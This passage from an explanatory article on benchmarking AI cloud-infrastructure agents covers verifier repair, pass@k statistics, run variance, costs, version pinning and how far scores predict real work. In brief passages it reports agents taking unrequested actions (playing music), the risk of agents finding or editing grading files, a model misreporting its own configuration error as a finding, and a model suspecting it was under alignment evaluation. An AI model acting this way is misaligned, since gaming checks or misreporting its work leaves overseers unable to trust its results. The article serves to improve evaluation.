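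Abrich ran the repaired tests on 13 earlier agent runs that had passed the original AppWorld tests, and all 13 passed again. In one of them, the agent had also started playing music that nobody requested, which showed that the repair didn't cover this side effect.

The builder can test whether the grading files are hidden by searching for them from inside the agent's environment with the agent's own credentials. The search should cover local folders, storage in the cloud account, setup logs and any websites the agent can reach. During grading, the verifier should use a clean copy of its files. Deng and colleagues apply the agent's patch in a separate container and replace the test folder, so an agent gains nothing by editing the tests. If an agent still finds the answers during a real run, the builder can close the gap, repeat the affected attempts and publish both sets of results.

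Finally, people should read a sample of the results from every task, including passes. Builders tend to look at failures because those prompt complaints, but 10 of the 12 passing answers in the failed-stack task contained no usable command. Failures need reading too. Abrich cites a study of five computer-use benchmarks by Dong and colleagues, which didn't examine passes but found that 15.3 percent of 150 sampled failures had been wrongly marked as failures.

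A judging model can help choose which results to read, but it may miss unwanted changes. In another study that Abrich cites, the model best at spotting them correctly identified the type of mistake in only 24.1 percent of 232 runs with such changes.

The reader should work out what separates the passes from the failures. In each of Classmethod's two tasks, one detail explained almost every verdict. In the traffic-records task, the verdict depended on whether the answer named the two unused log groups, which an engineer would need to know about to understand the confusion. In the failed-stack task, it depended on an option that AWS doesn't allow in that situation. The pass rates alone would not have shown which task was faulty.

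## Repeating runs and paying for them

Even with a sound verifier, an agent rarely gets the same score twice on a live account. The agent may try different commands, the environment may respond more slowly, or AWS may have changed a service since the last run. Repeated attempts average out the agent's variation and some of the environment's, but they can't fix a task whose reference solution no longer works on AWS.

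### Pass@1 and pass@k

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so an agent can fail a case that it solved before. Pass@1 is the share of cases an agent solves in a single attempt, usually averaged over several runs. Pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts, and NSync's headline scores use this measure. The baseline agent that Yang and colleagues tested had a pass@1 of 49 percent and a pass@3 of 71 percent.

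If the baseline had a 49 percent chance on every case, it would fail all three runs of a case 13 percent of the time (0.51³), and its pass@3 would be 87 percent. Its actual pass@3 is lower, which suggests that the agent solves some cases nearly every time and others hardly ever, so retries help only with the cases in between.

A builder who makes more than k attempts can use all of them. If an agent makes n attempts at a case and c succeed, the usual estimate is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n include a success:

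```
pass@k = 1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)
```

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If two of five attempts succeed, only one of the ten ways to choose three attempts contains no success, so the case counts as 0.9 towards pass@3. The benchmark's score is the average over all cases.

Pass@k suits work where somebody can recognise the right answer, such as an engineer who reads three proposed edits and keeps one. Gao and colleagues warn that a best-of-three result doesn't show how reliable an agent is when it works unattended. In InfraBench, eight of the 18 combinations of agent program and model each completed nine of the 12 tasks perfectly at least once in three attempts. Although these eight had the same best-of-three result, the share of their single attempts that were perfect ranged from 56 to 72 percent. A retry also doesn't restore a database that the failed attempt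 deleted, so for repair tasks a builder should also report how many cases the agent solved on every attempt.

### How far apart the runs were

The baseline agent's three runs on NSync's benchmark gave these pass@1 scores:

| Project | Cases | Average | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lab12 | 96 | 63% | 52% | 78% |
| flask | 94 | 40% | 31% | 47% |
| ssm3 | 103 | 51% | 49% | 52% |
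| live-score | 61 | 38% | 34% | 39% |
| mega-mesh | 18 | 53% | 47% | 59% |

Anyone who ran flask only once could have reported 31 percent or 47 percent for the same agent.

The spread on lab12 is too wide to be chance. If the attempts were independent, repeated runs of its 96 cases would have a standard deviation of at most 5 points, but the published figure is 11. Something probably affected many attempts in the same run, such as a change to the hosted model or a faulty reset, but Yang and colleagues don't give a cause.

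They also publish a range of 43 to 55 percent for the baseline's overall score. Those numbers match the average of the five projects' lowest scores and the average of their highest scores. The lowest scores may come from different runs, so the overall score may have varied less than the range suggests.

On every project, NSync's worst run beat the baseline's best, so its advantage doesn't depend on a lucky run. The evidence that its notes from earlier cases help is weaker. They raised the overall pass@1 from 76 to 80 percent, but the ranges of the two versions overlap. Yang and colleagues also conclude that the notes reduce variation between runs, but the published standard deviation is 5 points with or without them, and on flask it rose from 1 point to 8 with the notes. That increase would make sense if the notes helped or misled the agent depending on which cases came first.

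### The standard error of 18 cases

Three runs of the same cases don't show how the score might change with different cases. The standard error estimates this. For a score p on n cases, with one attempt each:

```
standard error = sqrt( p × (1 - p) / n )

mega-mesh: sqrt( 0.53 × 0.47 / 18 ) = 0.118
```

The standard error for mega-mesh is about 12 points, so a 95 percent interval, roughly two standard errors either side of the score, runs from 30 to 76 percent. An agent that scored 65 percent on these 18 cases would not clearly be better than the baseline. The published pass@1 scores are closer to multiples of 1/17 than of 1/18, so those runs may be missing a case, but this hardly changes the result.

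This formula works badly near 0 or 100 percent. NSync solved 17 of the 18 cases within three attempts, so the formula would give an interval extending above 100 percent. The Wilson interval, which avoids this problem, runs from 74 to 99 percent.

More attempts at the same 18 cases would help only a little. If half the variation comes from differences between cases, which is consistent with the baseline's pass@1 and pass@3 on mega-mesh, three attempts per case would reduce the standard error from 12 points to 10. Running 54 different cases once each would take the same number of attempts and reduce the standard error to 7 points, as long as the new cases weren't close variants of the old ones.

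The same caution applies to the whole benchmark. Treating its 372 cases as independent gives the baseline a standard error of 2.6 points. For estimating how the agent would do on another project, the relevant sample is the five projects, and the standard error of their average is 4.6 points. Gao and colleagues take this more careful approach with InfraBench, calculating standard errors from the 12 task averages instead of the 36 attempts.

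### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, a builder can compare them task by task. This removes variation from some tasks being harder than others, so the builder can detect smaller differences than by comparing the agents' average scores.

Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, reports results on 186 Terraform tasks for a small model that could look up documentation. The model solved 45.7 percent of the tasks (interval 38.7 to 52.9), and 53.2 percent (interval 46.1 to 60.3) after an automatic procedure improved its instructions. Although the intervals overlap, comparing the two versions task by task gives stronger evidence of an improvement. The improved version solved 24 tasks that the original failed, and failed only 10 that the original solved. McNemar's test, which uses only these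 34 tasks, gives a 2.6 percent probability of a difference at least this large if neither version were better.

Each version ran once, with its randomness setting at zero. Jouini acknowledges that this doesn't measure variation from changes to a hosted model or from how its servers process requests. The test shows that the two recorded runs differ by more than chance in the selection of tasks would explain, but repeating each run would strengthen the evidence.

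To make such comparisons possible, a builder has to publish the verdict for every task and attempt. Two percentages aren't enough.

### When the environment varies

Slow networks and busy servers can change a score as much as a new model does. Fortune (2026) reported that AWS researchers found benchmark results can shift by 5 to 10 percentage points depending on the reliability of the model's servers, the network speed during software installation and the time limit. InfraBench's best two combinations are 4.9 points apart, which is less than the shifts those researchers found.

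Time limits matter especially on a live account because the time needed to create resources varies. InfraBench usually allows an agent 30 minutes. If a task requires a new database, and AWS takes 15 minutes to create it in one attempt and 20 in another, the agent in the second attempt has a third less time for the rest of the task. A builder can reduce this effect by creating slow resources before the agent starts, or by stopping the clock while AWS creates them. Stopping the clock needs care because an agent can use the waiting time to investigate.

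SREGym shows how much the environment can affect an agent's results. Clark and colleagues deliberately injected two disturbances every five minutes, each lasting two minutes. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent both diagnosed and repaired the fault.

| Agent and model | Without disturbances | With disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 39.6% |
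| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 was slightly ahead of Codex in the quiet environment but six points behind it in the noisy one. Differences in the environment between runs can therefore change the ranking as well as the scores.

To compare agents fairly, a builder should alternate their attempts at each case over the same few hours, using the same pool of accounts. If one agent runs on Monday and the other on Friday, nobody can tell whether a difference in their results comes from the agents or the days.

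### When the reference scripts stop working

Cloud providers and tool makers keep changing their products, so parts of a benchmark can stop working even if its files stay the same. The clearest evidence comes from IaC-Eval's reference scripts. When Nekrasov and colleagues ran them for their rework of the benchmark, 89 percent passed Terraform's initialisation step, which downloads the necessary plug-ins, but only 59 percent produced a plan without errors.

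Age may not explain all these failures. Nekrasov and colleagues attribute them to code errors and missing packages, but don't separate scripts that had stopped working from scripts that never worked. Either way, about four in ten tasks had no working solution to show that they were solvable. A model could still pass some of them, because the grading doesn't use the reference script.

The checking software had similar problems. IaC-Eval depended on a particular version of its policy checker but didn't document which one. After Nekrasov and colleagues updated the checker to version 1.1.0, some of the specifications still failed.

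In July 2026, Jouini released IaC-Eval v2, with 186 of the original 458 tasks moved to Terraform 1.15 or later and version 6 of its AWS plug-in. Jouini ran the reference solutions again and corrected specifications that had rejected valid plans. Some faults remain:

- Four tasks need a compressed file that isn't there, so the plan fails whatever the model writes.
- Two have rules that contradict each other, and one looks for a value in the wrong part of the plan.
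- Eleven require a particular label for a resource, such as "example", that the instruction never mentions. NSync's verifier avoids this problem by renaming resources before it compares them.

These 18 tasks make up about a tenth of the new version. Scores on the new version also aren't comparable with scores on the original, because more than half the original tasks are gone and the software is different. GPT-4 solved 19 percent of the original tasks and the later GPT-4o solved 41 percent of the new set, but those scores don't show how much of the difference comes from the model.

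A benchmark on a live account can decay faster, because AWS has to accept the deployment as well as the plan. Running the reference solutions before each evaluation finds tasks that have stopped working, but not tasks that have become easier or harder. To detect such changes, the builder can keep one old agent, with its software and model fixed, and rerun it each time. If its score falls by ten points, the environment has probably changed. An open-weight model is best for this because anyone can download and keep its files, while the maker of a hosted model may withdraw it.

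### What to pin and publish

To pin a version means to require exactly that version whenever the benchmark runs. Jouini's requirement for the AWS plug-in, `~> 6.0`, accepts every later release numbered 6, so two groups could still use different releases. A stricter setting in the Terraform files looks like this:

```
terraform {
  required_version = "= 1.15.0"
  required_providers {
    aws = {
      source  = "hashicorp/aws"
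      version = "= 6.0.0"
    }
  }
}
```

Terraform also writes a lock file that records the exact plug-in releases it chose. The builder should publish that file with the tasks.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Versions of Terraform or the CDK, plug-ins and checking software | A new version may reject old settings or change the defaults |
| Region | Available services and prices differ |
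| Account quotas | They decide how many copies of a project can run at once |
| Exact model checkpoint | A product name can cover several versions of a model |
| Agent software, settings and time limit | They are part of what the score measures |
| Date and time of every attempt | They help to connect odd results with outages or changes at AWS |
| Every verdict and log | Others can compare agents task by task and look for grading errors |
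| Failed setups | They affect the cost and can bias the sample |

Gao and colleagues fix both the agent program's version and the model checkpoint. They exclude routers, which choose a model for each request, because they can switch models without notice. Knowing only which agent program was used reveals little about performance, since the average InfraBench score with Claude Code ranged from 52.6 to 89.2 percent depending on the model.

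The builder should also publish the number of failed setups for each project, even though they don't count against the agent. If a large project often fails to deploy and the builder gives up on it, the completed attempts will come mostly from small projects.

A builder can't pin AWS itself to a fixed version, and some settings are less flexible than they look. For example, aws-bench's setup works only from the us-east-1 region, according to InfoQ. Old tool versions also stop working eventually. When that happens, the builder should release a new numbered version of the benchmark and rerun at least a few earlier agents on it, so that readers can relate the old scores to the new ones.

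### A budget formula

The cost of an evaluation on a live account is roughly:

```
total = N × (D + W + R) × H  +  N × (M + J)  +  S

N = number of attempts, including failed setups
D, W, R = hours to deploy, work and reset
H = price of the deployed resources per hour
M, J = cost of the agent's model and of judging, per attempt
S = staff time
```

Usage charges, such as those for data transfer and stored logs, are extra. The number of resources is a poor guide to H, because firewall rules, permission roles and subnets usually have no hourly charge. Machines, databases and network gateways account for most of the bill.

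The example below is hypothetical. Its list price comes from *Cost*, an AWS page for a load-testing system. Ten containers, each with two virtual processors and 4 gigabytes of memory, cost $29.62 for 30 hours in the US East region, or about $0.10 per container per hour. The small project costs as much to run as one such container, and the large project costs as much as 20. Each project has 100 cases, with three attempts per case.

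The small project's model cost is $1.60 per attempt, the average for Claude Code with Fable 5 in InfraBench. Multiplying that by 2.3 gives about $3.70 for the large project, because NSync's baseline used 2.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) on mega-mesh as on lab12. The times, the judging cost of five cents per attempt and the staff rate of $80 an hour are assumptions.

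| | Small project | Large project |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 300 | 300 |
| Deployment, work and reset | 5 + 10 + 5 minutes | 40 + 20 + 60 minutes |
| Price of resources per hour | $0.10 | $2.00 |
| Cloud resources | $10 | $1,200 |
| Agent's model | $480 | $1,110 |
| Judging | $15 | $15 |
| Staff | 20 hours, $1,600 | 60 hours, $4,800 |
| Total | $2,105 | $7,125 |

Staff time is the largest and least certain item in both columns. It depends mostly on how often somebody has to repair a failed reset. The cloud bill is trivial for the small project but slightly higher than the model bill for the large one, where the agent works for only 20 of the 120 minutes that AWS charges for.

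Running the attempts one after another would take 100 hours for the small project and 25 days for the large one. Splitting the large project's attempts across ten accounts would cut the time to two and a half days without raising the resource bill, if the organisation's quotas allow it.

The table also leaves out the cost of testing the verifier. Running the six scripted runs described earlier for each task would add 600 deployments for 100 tasks. Deploying and resetting the large project each time would cost another $2,000 before any real agent had started, which is a good reason to test several near misses on one deployment.

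Forgetting to delete cloud resources can cost more than the evaluation itself. One copy of the large project left running for a month would cost about $1,460.

Precise comparisons are also expensive. If two agents each solve about half the cases, measuring the difference between them to within ten points at 95 percent confidence takes about 190 cases per agent when results aren't compared task by task. At the large project's price of $7.75 per attempt, excluding staff, this costs about $3,000 for both agents. A five-point margin needs four times as many cases and costs about $12,000.

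### What published benchmarks have spent

InfraBench has the most detailed figures for model costs. Gao and colleagues estimate the cost of each combination's 36 attempts, at the prices of the time. The last column divides that cost by the number of attempts with a perfect score.

| Agent program and model | Cost of 36 attempts | Perfect attempts | Cost per perfect attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, MiMo V2.5 | $0.82 | 14 | $0.06 |
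| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Flash | about $1.00 | 17 | $0.06 |
| Cursor CLI, Grok 4.5 | $15.47 | 27 | $0.57 |
| Claude Code, Fable 5 | $57.82 | 28 | $2.07 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.5 Flash | $193.93 | 23 | $8.43 |

The most expensive combination, which used Gemini 3.5 Flash, was far from the best. It read about 228 million tokens in total, roughly 60 million of them in a single 1,630-step attempt at the Pelican incident. A few runaway attempts can therefore dominate the bill, and a limit on tokens or steps would protect the budget better than a low price per token. The cost per perfect attempt can also mislead, because it doesn't show that MiMo V2.5 had no perfect attempts on half of the tasks.

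SREGym's agents averaged between 413,000 and 1.98 million tokens per run. With three runs of 90 problems, that comes to between 112 million and 535 million tokens for one agent in one kind of environment. Using more tokens didn't reliably produce better results. Codex used the most tokens but solved fewer problems than Claude Code, and Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 came within six points of Claude Code in the quiet environment with a little over half the tokens. Clark and colleagues attribute the lower token use to Stratus filtering the monitoring data before passing it to its model.

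Their average repair times, from 376 to 1,349 seconds, can be used to budget working time. The slower averages include runs that reached the 30-minute limit.

On NSync's benchmark, the baseline used an average of 0.69 million tokens per case, NSync 0.47 million, and NSync without its notes 0.40 million. Each of the three agents attempted all 372 cases three times, for a total of 3,348 attempts. If the averages for each project hold for every run, the agents processed about 1.6 billion tokens.

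No live-cloud benchmark appears to have published its cloud bill. Yang and colleagues report tokens and steps but not what they paid AWS for deploying five projects hundreds of times. AWS announced aws-bench without a cost figure. InfraBench's cost estimates cover only the models, since the tasks ran on a research testbed. Anyone planning a benchmark on a live account therefore has to measure the cost of a few trial cases first.

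A full run can cost far more than a small one. The official aws-bench procedure needs access to an organisation's management account and some expensive resources. Classmethod ran four diagnostic tasks in a single account for almost nothing in AWS charges. The agent and the judge used credits for AWS's Kiro, at $0.02 per credit.

The choice of model affected the cost even when the cloud was almost free. In Classmethod's *Trying aws-bench's Step Functions Diagnostic Task with 17 Models in Kiro CLI* (2026), each model attempted one of the four tasks three times, and the credits spent per correct answer varied widely.

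Some agents charge by time instead of tokens. AWS's DevOps Agent costs $0.0083 per second, or about $30 an hour, according to Classmethod's *AWS DevOps Agent のコスト情報を Cost Explorer や CUR から調べてみた*. At that rate, repairs that take SREGym's average times would cost between $3 and $11 each. If billing continues while the agent waits for resources, a 15-minute wait for a database adds about $7.50, many times the price of the database. The builder can limit these charges by deploying everything possible before the agent starts.

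### What each saving loses

Sharing a deployment between attempts is the best way to save money on tasks where the agent only reads from the cloud. In the example above, the builder could deploy each of the large project's 100 cases once and run its three attempts in turn. This would cut the resource bill from $1,200 to about $530 and the number of resets from 300 to 100. The saving grows with the number of agents, since they can all use the same deployment.

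However, the attempts are then no longer fully independent. If AWS created one resource incorrectly, all three attempts at that case will fail, and the agent will look consistently bad at it. The builder can check for this by repeating a few cases on fresh deployments.

Running a random 30 of the 100 cases would cut the cloud and model bills by 70 percent. It would also raise the standard error from 5 points to 9 for an agent that solves half the cases. Thirty cases are enough to detect a broken agent or a large improvement, but not to rank two similar agents. The builder should choose the subset before seeing any scores and include every project and type of change.

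Choosing the cheapest tasks limits what a benchmark measures, as well as making its scores less precise. Classmethod's four tasks all require a written diagnosis, so their scores don't measure whether an agent can build or repair infrastructure. Cheap tasks also tend to leave out databases and network gateways, which AWS charges for by the hour and are often the hardest to recover after a mistake.

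Another option is to run every case once and add attempts only where two agents' scores are close. This works if the builder decides beforehand how many attempts to add and gives both agents the same number. Stopping as soon as the favoured agent is ahead would bias the result. Retrying only the failures would also bias it, because the score would then mix pass@1 and pass@k.

Shorter time limits save money on every attempt, but they change what the benchmark measures. Stratus with Kimi K2.5 averaged 1,349 seconds per repair in SREGym's quiet environment, so a 15-minute limit would turn some of its slow successes into failures. Codex averaged 376 seconds, so the limit would affect it much less.

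During development, an emulator can replace many live deployments. The builder can use it to find typing errors in the setup scripts, crashes in the verifier and tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. Moving half of the 600 scripted runs to an emulator would cut the large project's testing bill by about $1,000. Every reference solution and at least one near miss per task should still run on AWS before the builder publishes a score.

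## Judging what a score says about real cloud work

A sound verifier and enough repeated runs produce a reliable score for one agent on one set of tasks. But someone deciding whether to let that agent work in a company's cloud account needs to predict how well it would do there. Benchmark builders use real projects and live accounts because they expect these to improve that prediction. How much these help depends on which parts of the real job the benchmark copies.

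### Four kinds of realism

Code is realistic if people wrote it for use, with the quirks and dependencies that brings. A change is realistic if it resembles one that engineers make or a fault that occurs in practice. An environment is realistic if it responds as the real system would, with the same delays, errors and permissions. Working conditions are the rest of the job, such as unclear requests, colleagues, customers, interruptions and the system's history.

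A benchmark can have one of these without the others. *DevOps-Gym* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has realistic code but no cloud account. Its 704 tasks come from more than 30 Java and Go projects and require an agent to build software, monitor it for problems such as memory leaks, fix bugs and write tests.

Realistic changes were harder to get. Of the 34 monitoring tasks, only five reproduce real issues, and experts invented the faults in the other 29. Bug reports rarely include all the settings and inputs that trigger a fault, so reproducing and checking one monitoring or build issue took an expert more than ten hours. Coding agents were little help because they tended to plant a different error that was easier to trigger than the reported one. A builder who automates this step may therefore end up with easier tasks without noticing.

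Invented faults can still be difficult. The best agent solved 52 percent of the build tasks, which mostly come from real projects' failures, but only 21 percent of the monitoring tasks, which are mostly invented. The two groups involve different work, so the gap may not be due to inventing the faults.

| Benchmark | Code | Change | Environment | Working conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSync's | Five public Terraform projects | Mostly routine AWS jobs, applied through Terraform | Live AWS | One change at a time, nobody to ask |
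| SREGym | Demonstration applications | Injected faults, some combined | Live Kubernetes cluster without a cloud provider | Artificial traffic and optional disturbances |
| InfraBench | Open-source infrastructure software | Problems from interviews and public sources | Containers, virtual machines and physical servers | Some duties beyond the repair |
| DevOps-Gym | More than 30 Java and Go projects | Real issues and invented faults | Running software without a cloud account | Mostly single requests |
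| SWE-InfraBench | 34 CDK codebases | A hidden block of code to rewrite | None | A complete written instruction |

SREGym is nearly the reverse of DevOps-Gym. Its clusters are real, but much of the code was written for teaching or research. For example, the astronomy shop is a demonstration from a project that makes monitoring tools, and Clark and colleagues supplied their own flight-booking service and satellite simulator.

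### New faults on the same clusters

The three groups of SREGym problems described earlier provide the best evidence that a task's content affects the score. The table gives the share of runs without disturbances in which an agent both diagnosed and repaired the fault. Each agent attempted every problem three times.

| Agent and model | From older benchmarks (34 problems) | Similar faults in other places (43) | New kinds of failure (13) |
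|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 32.6% | 10.3% |

Memorised answers probably account for little of the fall. Models may have seen the older problems in training, since these were already public, but the middle column shows that the agents did about as well on similar faults in other places.

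The size of the fall is much less certain, because each problem in a group of 13 is worth 7.7 points. Treating the problems rather than the individual runs as the sample gives a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 62 points for Claude Code's 33-point fall, and about 19 to 72 points for the 46-point fall of Stratus with Sonnet 4.6. These models are no longer the strongest, so their scores are out of date even if the pattern still holds.

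The combined score hides a difference between the agents. Claude Code repaired 74 percent of the new failures and 72 percent of the older problems, but it correctly diagnosed only 38 percent of the new failures, compared with 75 percent of the older problems. Codex and Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 did worse on the new failures in both diagnosis and repair.

Some of the fall in diagnosis scores may come from the grading. Several of the new problems have two interacting causes, and under the checklist described earlier, an agent must name every component that contributed. Clark and colleagues found no run in which an agent named both causes on the problems where a system stays overloaded after the trigger has gone. In one of these problems, a setting made every program clear its memory too often on a cluster that was short of capacity. One agent noticed a delay of about 300 milliseconds between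 two services and concluded that a rule was slowing the network. No such rule existed, and the agent never looked at the memory setting.

All three groups ran on the same kind of live cluster, so the comparison shows that the choice of faults matters a great deal, but not how much the live environment contributes. The new failures differ from the older ones in how many causes they have and how deep in the system those causes lie, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

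### What the disturbances changed

SREGym's disturbances, described earlier, change one working condition. The table shows their effect on diagnoses and repairs separately:

| Agent and model | Correct diagnoses, quiet | Correct diagnoses, disturbed | Repairs, quiet | Repairs, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% | 63.7% | 61.9% |
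| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% | 40.4% | 41.9% |

Repair scores changed by less than two points for three of the four combinations. Clark and colleagues conclude that repair withstands disturbances better than diagnosis does, but Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 is a large exception.

Judging from the agents' logs, diagnosis probably suffered because an agent usually took the first plausible anomaly it found as the cause, and a disturbance produces more anomalies. In several runs, the agent found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it as unrelated to the disturbance it was investigating.

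The habit also appeared when the oddity was a normal feature of the application. In one problem, a database had the wrong password, so a service that depended on it kept crashing. Agents often blamed the service's low memory limit, although they had seen that the network connection worked and only the database connection failed. In one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause but still blamed the memory limit.

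Disturbances didn't lower every score. On the 13 new kinds of failure, Claude Code's combined success rate rose from 11 of 39 runs (28.2 percent) to 19 (48.7 percent). A disturbance might have prompted the agent to look more widely, but with so few problems, chance is at least as likely an explanation. The overall results are more reliable, and they suggest that a benchmark in an account without disturbances will overstate how well agents diagnose faults in a busy one.

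### Isolating the effect of a live account

Clark and colleagues argue for live systems over snapshots, which are saved collections of logs and measurements. A snapshot gives every agent the same evidence, but agents can only read it and can't try something to see how the system responds.

Their data show agents using the live system's response. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 repair attempts when its diagnosis was wrong and 1.88 when it was right, and it often found a working repair even after a wrong diagnosis. A snapshot would have recorded only the wrong diagnosis. A live system therefore lets a benchmark also test whether an agent can recover from its mistakes, though agents might still rank the same on snapshots.

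Measuring how the environment affects a score requires giving the same agents the same tasks in different environments. SREGym makes no such comparison, and NSync's evaluation ran its cases only on AWS. Mazhar and colleagues came closer by running tests on both emulators and real clouds, but these were already-written software tests, with no agent making choices.

Drift tasks would suit the experiment well, because the agent produces files and one verifier can grade them all. A builder could give each agent three versions of every case:

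1. The project's files, the log of the change and a saved description of every resource, with no account to query.
2. The same files and log, with an emulator that holds the mutated project.
3. The same files and log, with read-only access to the mutated project on AWS.

Suppose an agent solves 70 of 100 cases on the emulator and 60 on AWS, with 14 solved only on the emulator and four only on AWS. By McNemar's test, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 percent of the time if the environment made no difference. Ruling out ordinary variation in the agent would require repeated runs, and reading the 14 cases would show which errors the emulator failed to catch.

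The builder should look at the ranking as well as the scores. If every agent scores about ten points lower on AWS than on the emulator, the emulator is still good enough for choosing between them, though its scores overstate what each can do. Repair tasks are harder to compare this way, because an agent with only static files can propose a repair but not carry it out.

### From five projects to one company's account

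NSync scored 97 percent in tests on five projects, with one cloud provider and one tool. Its success rate on another provider is unknown, because the details that cause trouble differ between providers. Azure, for example, identifies most resources by names that users choose, so an agent reading an Azure log would encounter deleted and reused names more often than one reading an AWS log.

A Terraform score probably carries over fairly well to OpenTofu, which began as a copy of Terraform and uses almost the same language. It probably carries over less well to Pulumi, where engineers declare resources in ordinary programming languages, so an agent has to edit a different kind of code and use different commands.

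Most of the tasks are also short. SREGym and InfraBench generally allow half an hour for one problem and then reset the system, so they miss any trouble a repair causes later. For example, giving a program more permissions than it needs may fix a fault quickly but cause another problem days later. SRE-Marathon, which presents about sixty faults in an hour, is closer to real operations, but some real work, such as a database migration, can take weeks.

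Nobody else works on the system during a typical benchmark task. Yang and colleagues explain that the team responsible for a company's Terraform files often can't see when or why somebody changed the cloud resources. Its engineers have to search code, tickets and logs, and may struggle to tell lasting changes from temporary ones. In the benchmark, the agent receives the relevant log and can assume that every lasting change belongs in the files.

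Colleagues can make the work easier too. An engineer who finds port 22 open can ask who opened it. If a benchmark gives agents nobody to ask, its scores don't measure how well they ask questions. An agent that asks good questions might therefore do better in a company than on the benchmark, while one that never asks might do worse.

A slow or disruptive repair has few consequences in a benchmark without real customers. An agent that restores SREGym's hotel-booking service in 20 minutes passes, as does one that takes six. Clark and colleagues publish repair times separately, so readers can consider them, but a leaderboard that lists only success rates omits them. InfraBench's low cleanup scores are a similar reason for caution, because some duties continue after the service is restored.

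A fresh account is also tidier than one used for several years, which may contain forgotten machines, misleading names, nearly exhausted quotas and permissions that people are afraid to remove. Such clutter can mislead an agent, as an unrelated log group did in Classmethod's trial of aws-bench.

A builder can imitate some of this clutter by deploying two or three unrelated projects in the account, deleting parts of them and creating a few resources by hand. The verifier's list of expected resources then has to include the clutter. The clutter makes the task harder, but an old account would also contain things that help an agent, such as working examples of the company's usual settings.

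### Tied on an index, apart at work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested how well general benchmark scores predict performance on its own work. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, graded them and four other models on tasks Epoch's staff do. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

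In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the 11 tasks in an earlier round of the test in October, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that a score is the share of a human employee's requirements that the model's work met. They stress that a score of 65 percent is a failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back.

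A missed requirement can spoil the rest of an agent's work. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a small experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An infrastructure agent could similarly blame AWS for an error caused by its own permissions.

The two rounds suggest that the index and the work scores can move separately. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, and both scored 65 percent on Epoch's tasks in October. By November, Fable 5.2 had reached 174 on the index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and GPT-6.2 Astra was about level with it. The newer Astra gained several points on the index, but its work score was still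 65 percent. The comparison is only rough if Epoch changed its tasks between rounds, and in a set as small as October's 11, a few tasks can account for much of a 17-point gap.

An overall index averages results from different kinds of work, which explains part of the mismatch. Lee found that Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone, although GPT-6 Astra ranked higher overall. A company choosing an agent for Terraform work should look at results for similar work before an overall index.

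Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. Cloud benchmarks consist mostly of clearly defined tasks, because a verifier has to be able to grade them, so they may overstate how much of an engineer's job an agent can do.

A high score on tasks built from real jobs doesn't prove that an agent can do those jobs. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers a wide range of occupations, and hundreds of experts helped make it realistic. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on it, but the economic effects of AI remained muted. Slow adoption could explain some of that. However, agents still fall short of professionals on most projects in the Remote Labor Index, where people compare an agent's work on freelance projects with what a paid professional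 delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5, a newer model than GPT-5.2, matched or beat the professional on 15.8 percent of projects, the highest rate so far. The best rate was 2.5 percent when the benchmark was released.

Both benchmarks are arguably realistic, but results on one suggest that AI can match professionals, while results on the other suggest that it usually can't. The projects and grading differ, so a reader has to look at what each benchmark requires.

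A company can copy Epoch's approach on a small scale. It could collect 20 drift cases or incidents that its engineers have already resolved, recreate them in a test account and ask a reviewer whether each of the agent's results is acceptable without edits. With 20 cases, the 95 percent interval around a score of 50 percent extends about 22 points either side. That is too wide to rank two good agents, but the test would be enough to identify an agent that does well on public benchmarks and badly on the company's own code.

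### Agents that suspect a test

A benchmark can also mislead if an agent behaves differently when it thinks somebody is testing it. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that evaluates advanced models, tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). These evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often by giving it a chance to misbehave.

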